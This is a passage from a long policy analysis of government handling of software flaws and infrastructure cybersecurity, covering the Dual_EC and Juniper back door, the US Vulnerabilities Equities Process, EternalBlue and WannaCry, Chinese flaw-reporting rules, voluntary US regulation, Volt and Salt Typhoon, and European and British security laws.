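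An outside panel that reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014 said NIST had to be able to judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. Congress had given NIST that power in 1987 but had not given it enough cryptographers to use it.

Spies defend this kind of back door with an argument they call "nobody but us". Only the holder of d can use the back door, so it seems to leave everyone else safe. The case of Juniper Networks, whose firewalls protected many companies and US government agencies, is strong evidence against relying on this argument. Juniper used Dual_EC with its own Q. In 2012 intruders got into its source code and replaced that Q with one they had presumably chosen themselves. They didn't need anyone else's d, because they could choose a Q for which they already knew the d. By the time Juniper discovered the change in December 2015, the intruders could have been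 decrypting traffic passing through the affected firewalls for more than three years.

### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

Agencies can also find existing weaknesses instead of creating them. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from around 2010, to decide what to do with the weaknesses it finds. The government published the current rules in November 2017, when people were criticising it for hoarding exploits and then losing control of them (The Washington Times, 2017).

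The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing security flaws "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. An agency that learns of a flaw first checks that it is new and not publicly known. It then sends a description to the NSA, which administers the process, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day, and those with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, their specialists have seven more to settle the disagreement. If they can't, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

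The board has members from ten bodies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The NSA takes part through Defense and the FBI through Justice. Members consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, whether someone else is likely to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against how useful the flaw is to spies, soldiers and the police, and whether another method would work as well. They also consider the damage to American companies and alliances if the government's use of the flaw came out.

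The board tries to reach a consensus and decides by majority vote if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council, and a dispute can go as far as the president. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government normally tells the product's maker within seven business days. The board has to reconsider its decision every year if it keeps the flaw secret.

Some flaws never go through this process because a contract or an agreement with a foreign partner forbids it. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It had bought the use of the tool but not the details of the flaw, so it said it had nothing to submit for review.

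The public learns little about the results. In 2015, the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say how long it had used them first or how serious the other 9 percent were. According to a one-page government report released in 2025, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that had been through the process in an earlier year. The report did not include the number they withheld.

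### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is much riskier if other people are likely to find it. Two studies in 2017 produced very different estimates of that likelihood.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from an unnamed private research group. They checked whether the flaw behind each exploit had since become public, and almost 40 percent had not. They estimated that outsiders would find and publish about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. An exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than a year and a half.

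Those figures aren't very consistent. If flaws lasted 6.9 years on average and the risk of disclosure was the same every year, about 13 percent would become public in a year. The 5.7 percent figure is therefore rough and probably low.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined software makers' own records of more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted how often two people had independently reported the same flaw, and concluded that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are found at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure reached about 20 percent within 90 days.

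The two studies measured different kinds of flaw. RAND studied flaws that specialists had turned into working exploits, and those specialists made a living by finding what others had missed. The makers' records contain every reported flaw, including those that several people could find with the same automatic tool. They also cover heavily examined products, some of whose makers pay for reports.

RAND's method misses some rediscoveries too. If a Russian agency finds the same flaw as an American one and keeps it secret, RAND counts the flaw as unknown. The study by Herr and his colleagues has a similar gap, because makers usually patch a flaw soon after the first report and nobody reports it after that. The flaws an agency values most probably resemble RAND's sample more closely than Herr's, but the true rediscovery rate could be well above 5.7 percent.

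The difference matters more the longer an agency keeps a flaw. The table shows the chance that someone else will have found the flaw, assuming the yearly rate stays the same.

| Time kept | At 5.7% a year | At 15% a year | At 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| 3 years | 16% | 39% | 49% |
| 5 years | 25% | 56% | 67% |

At RAND's rate, an agency that discloses a flaw usually loses a useful tool without taking one away from its opponents, who mostly hold different flaws, as Paddy did in Anderson's example. At the higher rates, an agency that keeps a flaw for five years should expect someone else to have it. Herr and his colleagues suggested that up to a third of the zero-days discovered in use each year might be flaws that the US government had known about and kept. That figure depends on a guess about the size of the NSA's stockpile, so it is only a rough estimate.

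Both studies also predate AI models that can search code for flaws, and neither rate includes theft.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows shares files and printers over a network. It let an intruder take complete control of a computer remotely, without anybody clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. One former employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite", and officials had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep.

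In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Investigators have never publicly established how the group got them. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a worm that spread with EternalBlue, encrypted files and demanded $300 or more to restore them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, and the government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion or more. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher,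 limited the damage by registering a web address he found in the code, which worked as an off switch. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, so any company that did business in Ukraine could be infected. It looked like another ransomware attack, but victims had no way to get their files back. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

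EternalBlue was less responsible for the damage from NotPetya than for the damage from WannaCry, because NotPetya could also collect passwords from an infected computer's memory and use them to log in to other machines, even those patched against EternalBlue. WannaCry came 59 days after the patch was available and NotPetya came 105 days after, so many victims could have protected themselves.

The NSA still made both attacks easier. If it had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, users would have had five years to install the patch or replace their computers. Criminals would have learned about the flaw by studying the patch, as they routinely do, but they would have had to write their own exploit and would have found fewer vulnerable machines each year. Instead, the NSA benefited from the secret while hospitals and shipping companies suffered most of the damage, which was an externality,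 like the losses of Equifax's victims.

An agency can also give away a secret tool by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group widely linked to China had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec's best guess was that the group had captured the tools during an NSA attack and worked out how to build its own versions.

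### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, who was the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the 2017 rules came out and had earlier led the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that the government may need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked." A state that breaks into its opponent's computers can sometimes learn of an attack in time to stop it, and some of that information protects the same companies that the flaw leaves exposed.

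Officials add that other governments won't respond by disclosing the flaws they know about. A disclosure may also reveal how an agency works, since a target who learns of a flaw can search old records for signs that someone used it.

Some strong opponents of Clipper also supported the use of existing flaws. Blaze, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin and two colleagues argued in 2014 that police should use these flaws instead of making companies build new ways in, because that would make products weaker than they already were. But they also wanted the police to report each flaw to the maker straight away, and to use it only until the patch arrived.

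These arguments are strongest for a flaw that is very hard to find, in a product that few people outside the target country use. They are weak for an exploit like EternalBlue, which was both very valuable to the NSA and dangerous to lose because it worked on computers in almost every hospital and office in the world and could spread by itself.

### Britain and China

In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended taking the NSA's defensive division away from the agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and offensive staff in 2016. Britain did something similar that year by setting up its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) inside GCHQ, its equivalent of the NSA. Defenders there could draw on secret intelligence and some of the country's best specialists, which NIST never could.

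In 2018, GCHQ published its procedure for handling flaws. Like the American process, it starts from a presumption of disclosure, and GCHQ reviews the flaws it keeps at least once a year. A panel of specialists considers each case, and disagreements can go to the head of the NCSC, which gives a defender more say than in the American process. But the decisions stay largely within GCHQ, while the American board includes departments such as Commerce and Treasury. A commissioner who has been a senior judge oversees the process. GCHQ has not published a count of the flaws it keeps, so outsiders can't tell how well the process works.

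Both countries have since reported some very valuable flaws. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that attackers could have used to create another worm like WannaCry. In January 2020 the NSA reported a flaw that let attackers make hostile software appear to come from a trusted company, and for the first time allowed Microsoft to credit the agency publicly.

China's government learns of many security flaws from the people who find or fix them. Since September 2021, a company that makes network products in China has had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. Researchers normally may not publish a flaw before there is a patch, or give details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the maker needs 60 days to write a patch, officials know about the flaw for about 58 days while every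 user is still exposed.

The rule also has a defensive purpose, because it makes companies fix flaws and tell their customers, and it gives the government the information it needs to warn organisations such as hospitals. But Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 Atlantic Council report that the ministry shares the reports it receives with a national response centre, whose partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese groups use more zero-days. That is plausible but hard to prove, because researchers were also finding more zero-days used by criminals and other countries' hackers.

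The Chinese government has shown that it expects compliance. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program built into a vast number of other products. He told the volunteers who maintain it, as researchers elsewhere would have done. The ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

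Foreign companies have begun to take the rule into account. Microsoft gives selected security firms details of flaws shortly before it publishes patches, so they can prepare to protect their customers. In July 2025 Chinese groups started exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before the patch came out, and Microsoft investigated whether one of those firms had leaked the details. The next month it stopped sending sample exploit code to firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government.

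## How voluntary policy left private infrastructure exposed

Even when an intelligence agency reports a flaw and the maker writes a patch, the power company or water utility still has to install it. Private companies and local governments run most American infrastructure, and for nearly three decades the federal government has mostly asked them to protect it rather than required them to. Officials chose this approach in 1997 for respectable reasons, and their successors largely kept to it even as those reasons grew weaker.

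### The partnership of 1997

In 1996 President Clinton appointed the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection. Its 20 members came from agencies such as the NSA and the FBI, and from AT&T, IBM, the railways and a California power company. The commission reported in *Critical Foundations* (1997) that many people had the means to attack the country's infrastructure and that there was little defence against them, although it saw no sign of an imminent attack.

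The commission chose voluntary cooperation and "consciously avoided proposing significant changes in regulation". It argued that owners understood their systems better than officials did and already had a financial interest in keeping them running. It also hoped owners would be more open with a partner than with a regulator. Owners said they kept quiet about weaknesses because they feared bad publicity, lawsuits, competitors and, in many cases, new federal rules. In one survey, only 17 percent of the organisations attacked in the previous year had told the police. The commission proposed a clearing house for each industry, a council of chief executives and cabinet members, and protection from freedom-of-information requests and antitrust cases.

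The commission described how infrastructure owners weighed the cost of a disruption against the cost of preventing it. It said their willingness to spend depended on the disruptions they had already experienced. A power company that has never suffered a serious attack will therefore spend little on prevention, and it does not bear the losses that an outage would cause the hospitals it supplies.

Clinton adopted most of this approach in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), known as PDD-63. He gave the country five years, until May 2003, to become able to protect its critical infrastructure from seriously damaging attacks. Any interruptions were to be "brief, infrequent, manageable, geographically isolated". He preferred to rely on the market to achieve this, and agencies could regulate only after "a material failure of the market". The directive did not define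 such a failure or give anyone new authority to make owners meet the deadline. It also covered physical attacks, but the Congressional Research Service (2002) noted that officials had concentrated on computers.

The parts of the policy that lasted were those that required the least of companies. The FBI got a national warning centre, and several industries set up centres to share information about attacks. Many of these industry centres still exist.

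### The 2003 strategy

Richard Clarke, who ran cybersecurity policy under both Clinton and George W. Bush, wanted to go further. In September 2002 his office sent agencies a 340-page draft strategy. According to Government Executive's *Dissension, lobbying narrow administration's cyber plan* (2002), the version he published a few days later had 66 pages and no mandates. Seven industries and many agencies had to approve the strategy. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the White House was also reluctant to upset potential donors just before an election, though he thought Clarke had tried to do too much at once.

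CBS News' *Cyber Security Report Spreads Burden* lists some of the proposals that had been dropped. One would have required companies to pay into a fund for national computer security, and another would have restricted new wireless networks until the government approved their security. A third would have made internet providers screen traffic for attacks or give customers protective software. Clarke had compared selling fast internet access without such software to selling a car without a seat belt. Internet companies objected to the cost, and the head of Verisign warned that more security tended to slow down data.

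The cuts continued after publication. A later draft had 49 proposals instead of 86, according to CRN's *White House Trims Upcoming Cyber-Security Plan*. Government Executive's *National cybersecurity plan omits industry mandates* (2003) reports that by January 2003 the plan would encourage internet providers to set up a joint operations centre but not require them to build a central monitoring system. Industry wasn't unanimous. InfraGard, a group of private security specialists that the FBI had organised, told the White House that many of its members thought the same improvement was impossible without regulation.

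The White House published the final version, *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, in February 2003, three months before Clinton's deadline. The strategy ruled out regulation as a primary means of securing computers. The White House argued that broad rules would encourage companies to do the minimum, would soon be out of date, and might make systems more alike and so less secure. The last worry had some basis, since identical systems share their flaws, but it did not apply to every rule. A ban on factory-set passwords, for example, would not make two power companies' networks more alike.

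Issues in Science and Technology's *Cybersecurity* criticised the strategy for lacking incentives and for holding nobody responsible for results. It also rejected the argument that companies should be left alone because they knew their own systems best. Companies also choose and buy their own workplace safety equipment, but the government still sets and enforces standards. Communications of the ACM's *Why Isn't Cyberspace More Secure?* offers a political explanation for such restraint: in hard times a president "naturally prefers invisible risk to visible expense".

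### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

The closest Congress came to a general law was a bill from Senators Joseph Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican. Under the February 2012 version, the Department of Homeland Security would have assessed the risks in each sector and written security requirements for the most important infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Companies could have proposed their own standards, and the department could have overruled any that were too weak.

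The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, fought this as excessive interference. According to Power Magazine, the Chamber quoted a security executive who warned that the assessments could make Sarbanes-Oxley, a notoriously expensive accounting law, "seem inexpensive". Lieberman and Collins then dropped the mandatory standards. The Congressional Research Service's *S.3414 CRS Summary* (2012) describes the July version, under which industry groups would have proposed security practices for a federal council to approve. Owners who adopted them could have chosen their own methods, and would have received protection from punitive damages, faster security clearances and technical help. The bill would still have required owners of the most important infrastructure to report significant attacks. This category included only systems whose failure could cause mass casualties or evacuations,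 catastrophic economic damage or severe harm to national security.

The Chamber also opposed this version. In the Congressional Record (2012), Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, complained that even a voluntary programme was "not good enough for the Chamber of Commerce". Rosenzweig (2012), in *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, gave the conservative case against it. He thought officials would take years to write the standards, investors would avoid any product the standards might not approve, and lawyers would use the standards to sue companies that hadn't adopted them. He also argued that the government should not withhold threat information from owners of critical systems just because they had declined to join.

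Rosenzweig was right that the programme might not have stayed voluntary. The bill let agencies make the practices compulsory in industries they already regulated, and required agencies that chose not to do so to explain why to Congress. Supporters probably saw this as an advantage. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Ron Johnson proposed barring each agency from issuing such rules until auditors had confirmed that the agency itself met them. Given the poor state of the government's own networks, that could have delayed the rules for years.

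The bill needed 60 votes to proceed but got 52 in August and 51 in November. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Cybersecurity Legislation Vote* (2012) blamed Senate Republicans, while Republicans said Reid had refused a fair debate on amendments. The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time* describes a rival Republican bill that covered sharing threat information but set no infrastructure standards.

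Much of the Republican approach eventually became law. In 2015 Congress protected companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. President Obama had already issued an executive order in 2013 directing NIST to write the Cybersecurity Framework, a set of voluntary practices that many companies use.

### What happened where rules were binding

Electricity became the main exception to voluntary policy because of an accidental blackout. In August 2003, a failed alarm program and overgrown trees in Ohio helped cut off power to about 50 million people. Congress made reliability standards for the large-scale grid mandatory in 2005. Security rules followed in 2008, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

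Utilities soon found ways to reduce the work of complying. The first rules let each company decide which of its assets were critical. In 2009 Michael Assante, the security chief of the body that writes the standards, complained that only 29 percent of the power-station owners and operators surveyed had identified any. Some companies reportedly removed modern network connections because the rules covered only equipment that had them. Opponents of mandates predict this kind of box-ticking. But because the rules were binding, officials could see what companies were doing and change the requirements. A later version put all the relevant assets into high-, medium- or low-risk classes. In 2019 regulators fined one company $10 million for 127 violations.

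No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a blackout in the United States. That is only weak evidence that the rules work, because foreign governments may not yet have had a good enough reason to try.

For years the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had only published voluntary security guidelines for pipelines. In May 2021 criminals got into the Colonial Pipeline Company's network through an old remote-access account that required only a password. Colonial shut down a pipeline that carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel, and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Within three weeks the TSA ordered pipeline companies to report attacks within 12 hours.

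In July 2021 the TSA added detailed technical requirements, which it kept from the public. Pipeline operators complained that some, such as deadlines for installing patches, suited office computers but could interrupt pipeline controls. A year later the TSA rewrote the order to require results, such as preventing a break-in on the office network from reaching the pipeline controls, and let companies choose how to achieve them. The episode supports the objection that officials write unsuitable rules, but it also suggests that they can fix them fairly quickly.

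Water systems have far weaker rules. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check computer security during their regular inspections. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa, joined by two water industry associations, sued on the grounds that the agency had exceeded its powers and that small towns couldn't afford the changes. A court suspended the order, and the agency withdrew it in October. The next month, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a device that regulated water pressure for the town of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device was connected to the internet and apparently still had its factory password, 1111, so the hackers could get in much as Hess had got into computers in 1986.

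Security was harder for small towns to afford. A utility with 1,000 customers that pays a security specialist $100,000 a year spends $100 per customer, while one with a million customers spends ten cents. But this is also a reason for subsidies or shared specialists, because making a standard voluntary doesn't protect a town that can't afford to meet it.

There is better evidence that organisations can comply with security rules and still be insecure. Dourado and Castillo (2015), in *Poor Federal Cybersecurity Reveals Weakness of Technocratic Approach*, pointed out that NASA scored well on the federal government's security checklist in 2014 yet reported more security failures than any other agency. NASA may have been better at noticing and reporting failures, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found in a 2014 study of American healthcare organisations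 that voluntary security spending did more good than required spending. That fits the critics' argument, though well-run organisations are also more likely to spend voluntarily.

Companies may also hide problems from a regulator that can fine them. But under the voluntary system, most victims did not tell the police either. In 2022 Congress ordered critical infrastructure companies to report serious attacks within 72 hours. The requirement would take effect once CISA had written the detailed rules, but CISA missed the law's October 2025 deadline.

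On balance, the critics have a good case against long technical checklists but a much weaker one against a few basic requirements, such as a ban on factory passwords, a second login step for remote access, and reports of serious attacks. Such rules cost little and don't go out of date quickly. Colonial and Aliquippa each lacked one of these protections.

### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, which has major American military bases. According to the NSA (2024), the group's targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. The American agencies had high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt the equipment these organisations control if a major crisis or conflict broke out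 (Australian Signals Directorate, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*).

TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years* quotes CISA's finding that the Volt Typhoon hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The Record reported that some victims were small organisations with limited protection. One was a public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, whose network the group was in for about 300 days in 2023.

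The group often entered through flaws in firewalls and similar equipment that connects a network to the internet. Once inside, it mostly used the administrators' own tools, so security software had little hostile code to find. It also copied files of scrambled passwords and worked them out elsewhere, as Hess had done. To hide its location, it sent its traffic through old routers in American homes and small offices, many of which no longer received security updates from their makers. The FBI got a court order and removed the group's software from hundreds of these routers.

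China has denied involvement. The official account of the group's purpose is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a small water utility has few secrets worth years of effort. The campaign also undermines the idea that owners will protect themselves out of self-interest, because the intruders did the owners almost no immediate harm, and the people most at risk from a later attack were the owners' customers and the armed forces.

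### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into telephone and internet companies to gather information. The public learned of the campaign in autumn 2024, and by the end of that year the White House had counted nine American telecom companies among the victims. The intruders collected records of who had called whom, listened to some calls and targeted the phones of presidential candidates. They also reached the systems that carriers had built to let police carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

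CISA (2025) and its partners later described this activity as part of a worldwide campaign to gain long-term access to networks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) said the stolen data can help Chinese intelligence follow its targets' "communications and movements around the world". The NSA linked the activity to three Chinese companies that serve the Ministry of State Security and the army. The FBI counted more than 200 American victims and activity in 80 countries, though SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) combines these figures into a single total.

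The intruders relied on known flaws, including one in Cisco equipment for which a patch had existed since 2018. When the agencies published their advice in August 2025, they had not seen the group use any zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor). Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, said that at one company a single administrator's account had controlled more than 100,000 routers. She concluded that voluntary practices were not enough against China, Russia and Iran.

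### The telecom rules that lasted ten months

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded on 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office. It ruled, with immediate effect, that a 1994 wiretapping law already obliged telephone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed requiring them and other communications companies to write plans for managing security risks and certify each year that they had done so.

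Three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider its ruling. On 20 November 2025, under a Republican chairman, Brendan Carr, the commission voted two to one to cancel the ruling and withdraw the proposal. Carr argued that the ruling had misread the law and was too vague to help anyone. He preferred narrower rules, such as those on undersea cables, and said carriers had agreed to patch faster, tighten access and look harder for intruders. Anna Gomez, the Democrat who voted against, objected that nobody could enforce such promises.

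Carr had a point about the law, because Congress wrote it to help the police tap phones. But requiring a company to certify that it has a security plan is about the lightest obligation a regulator can impose, and the FCC did not replace it with any other general security requirement.

Britain had stricter rules. Its Telecommunications (Security) Act of 2021 gives carriers specific duties, with fines of up to 10 percent of turnover for breaching them. Neuberger said her British colleagues had told her that such rules would have helped to find and contain Salt Typhoon sooner. Nobody has tested this claim, and her colleagues were not neutral about their own law.

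The United States has used binding rules mainly against Chinese companies. The FCC refused China Mobile permission to offer telephone service in 2019, and revoked China Telecom's permission in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022. But in August 2026 House investigators found that three state-owned Chinese firms still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the country (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That doesn't prove the firm helped the intruders, since internet traffic crosses many companies' networks, but it does show that banning one kind of service had removed little of the firms' presence.

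The next proposal for American carriers was also voluntary. In September 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to create a working group of officials, carriers and suppliers. The group would have 18 months to agree on best practices and would review them every two years or after a major incident (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Companies could ask independent assessors to certify them. Cruz contrasted the bill with "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". The White House had made a similar argument in 2003. The FCC had already withdrawn its safeguards when the bill was introduced (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

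Even if Congress had passed the bill immediately, carriers might not have had the practices until spring 2028, three and a half years after the break-ins became public. The bill's sponsors emphasised that companies could decide for themselves, but certification might still help if large customers, such as the government, refused to buy from carriers without it.

### The "Secure by Design" pledge

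The Biden administration also tried persuasion on the companies that make software. In May 2024 CISA got 68 of them to sign its "Secure by Design" pledge, and more than 300 eventually did. They promised to make a good-faith effort within a year towards seven goals:

- wider use of a second login step
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of at least one common type
- more customers installing patches
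- a public policy for people who report flaws
- complete public records of flaws
- better logs for customers who have to investigate a break-in

Some signatories made important changes. Amazon and Microsoft, for instance, made a second login step compulsory for administrators of their cloud services, though Amazon had announced the first stage of this requirement before the pledge existed. Other companies chose what to measure in the progress reports they published. CISA could not inspect or punish anyone, and it published no overall count of the results. Since companies also chose whether to sign, it is hard to tell how much difference the pledge made.

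Signing did not guarantee secure products. Ivanti was one of the original signatories, and in January 2025 intruders were exploiting a zero-day in its remote-access product. The flaw was a stack overflow, and Ross Anderson had suggested using a better compiler to remove all flaws of that type at once. The two officials who had led the programme left CISA in April 2025.

In its national strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration admitted that voluntary measures alone had produced inadequate and inconsistent results. It wanted minimum requirements for infrastructure and legal liability for careless software makers, but Congress did not pass a law on either. In January 2026 the Trump administration stopped requiring agencies to collect standard security declarations from their software suppliers and let each agency decide what to ask for. In its own national strategy that March, it put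 more weight on disrupting foreign hackers, promised to streamline regulation and warned against turning defence into a costly checklist.

### Binding law in Europe and Britain

The European Union has chosen to regulate both the organisations that run infrastructure and the companies that sell them technology. Britain is extending its rules for operators. Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover, the higher amount is the limit.

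| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, such as power, water and health | Manage security risks; give first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | National laws due October 2024 | At least €10 million or 2% for the most important organisations |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of hardware and software | Design products securely; supply patches; report exploited flaws | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |
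| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers and importers of products, including software | Compensate people harmed by a defective product | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | No general limit on compensation |
| British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Infrastructure operators, data centres, IT service companies and key suppliers | Manage risks; give first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | Introduced November 2025 | £17 million or 4% for most serious breaches |

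The Cyber Resilience Act deals most directly with the market failures that left buyers with insecure software. From December 2027, a maker may not sell a product in the EU with known exploitable flaws, and must ship it with secure settings. It must also provide free security updates for at least five years, or for as long as people are expected to use the product if that is shorter. Makers can assess most products themselves, but outside assessors must examine some of the most sensitive, such as firewalls. Importers and sellers must check that the maker has met its obligations. Cars and medical devices have their own rules, and volunteers who write free software outside a business are exempt. For a company with more than €600 million in turnover, fines can reach 2.5% of turnover. A company with €100 billion in turnover could owe €2.5 billion, far more than most breaches have cost software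 makers.

As of December 2026, only part of the Act applies. Since September, a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. It must send details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a patch or other remedy. These reporting rules cover older products too. But the article that sets the fines doesn't apply until December 2027, so enforcement is weaker until then.

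The EU's reporting rule resembles China's, but it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. In 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned that spies could misuse or steal a collection of unpatched flaws. The rule's narrow scope reduces that danger, and so does letting the response team delay passing on a report for security reasons, but neither removes it.

The Product Liability Directive changes liability after harm occurs by treating software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect. The maker cannot avoid liability through a licence clause or by arguing that a hacker contributed to the harm. Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026.

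Yet the Directive would not have helped most of the victims described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of personal files. A company can't claim when a hacker destroys its business records. Nor can a person claim for a data leak alone, so Equifax's victims would have had to rely on other laws.

Binding rules can also be slow to take effect. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline for writing NIS2 into national law, the European Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 member states for failing to do so fully.

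Britain's bill gives regulators authority over companies that manage other organisations' computers. An intruder who breaks into one of these companies can gain access to hundreds of its customers at once. Victims must follow their first warning with a full report within 72 hours, and ministers can order an organisation to act when national security is at risk. Since April 2024, Britain has also banned makers from selling internet-connected consumer products with a shared default password and required them to tell buyers how long security updates will last.

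American customers may benefit from the European rules, because makers often prefer to sell one version of a product everywhere, as they did with weak encryption in the 1990s. But companies can treat regions differently. When Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025, it offered European consumers another year of free security updates after pressure from consumer groups. Americans had to pay $30, redeem reward points or back up their settings to Microsoft's cloud.

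## Why governments left their own systems insecure

Governments can order their own departments to change default passwords without any industry's consent, even when they cannot persuade a water company to do the same. But intruders have kept getting into government networks too, so reluctance to regulate business explains only part of the failure.

GAO, Congress's auditor, put the security of federal information on its list of high-risk areas in 1997, and it is still there 29 years later. GAO extended the entry to critical infrastructure in 2003 and to personal data in 2015. To get an area off the list, officials have to show committed leadership, enough people and money, a plan, a way to monitor progress, and results.

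GAO's auditors examine who can log in to an agency's systems and what they can do there, whether staff install patches and use secure settings, and whether the agency could recover from an attack. The auditors can only recommend changes. In June 2024 GAO said it had made 1,610 public recommendations on cybersecurity since 2010, and that agencies had not yet carried out 567 of them, or 35 percent. This count is a crude measure of danger because it also includes recommendations on infrastructure and privacy, and treats a missing document the same as an unpatched server.

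### Systems up to 60 years old

For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), 24 large agencies named the old systems that most needed replacing. GAO scored these 69 systems on age, running costs, known flaws and other attributes, and identified the 11 worst. Those 11 were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. The oldest manages defence contracts. Two at the Treasury process taxes, and one at the Interior Department helps run dams and power plants, using some hardware as old as the system itself.

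Seven of the 11 systems had known vulnerabilities that only modernisation could fix. Eight could not support "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting whoever is already inside.

Age alone does not make a system easy to break into. Both Treasury systems run on hardware that is no more than a year old and that its makers still support. One agency told GAO that it had disconnected its unpatchable system from the internet and its own network. In 2016 GAO found 8-inch floppy disks in a nuclear command system, but a hacker abroad would have had trouble reaching them. The worst cases were the systems at Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency, where the makers no longer supported any of the hardware or software.

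The 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79 percent of their technology budgets, on running and maintaining existing technology in fiscal year 2025. GAO's Dave Hinchman still put the share at around 80 percent in November 2026 (Matthews, *US has cyber attack time bomb, says ex-White House chief*, 2026). The $83 billion covers every existing system, including ones bought last year. GAO could not tell how much goes to legacy systems because the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) does not make agencies identify them. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral who works on cyber policy at a Washington think tank, therefore overstates the problem when he says the government spends this money "simply to keep old systems secure" (*Government tech debt is a national security risk*, 2026).

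### Why agencies keep them

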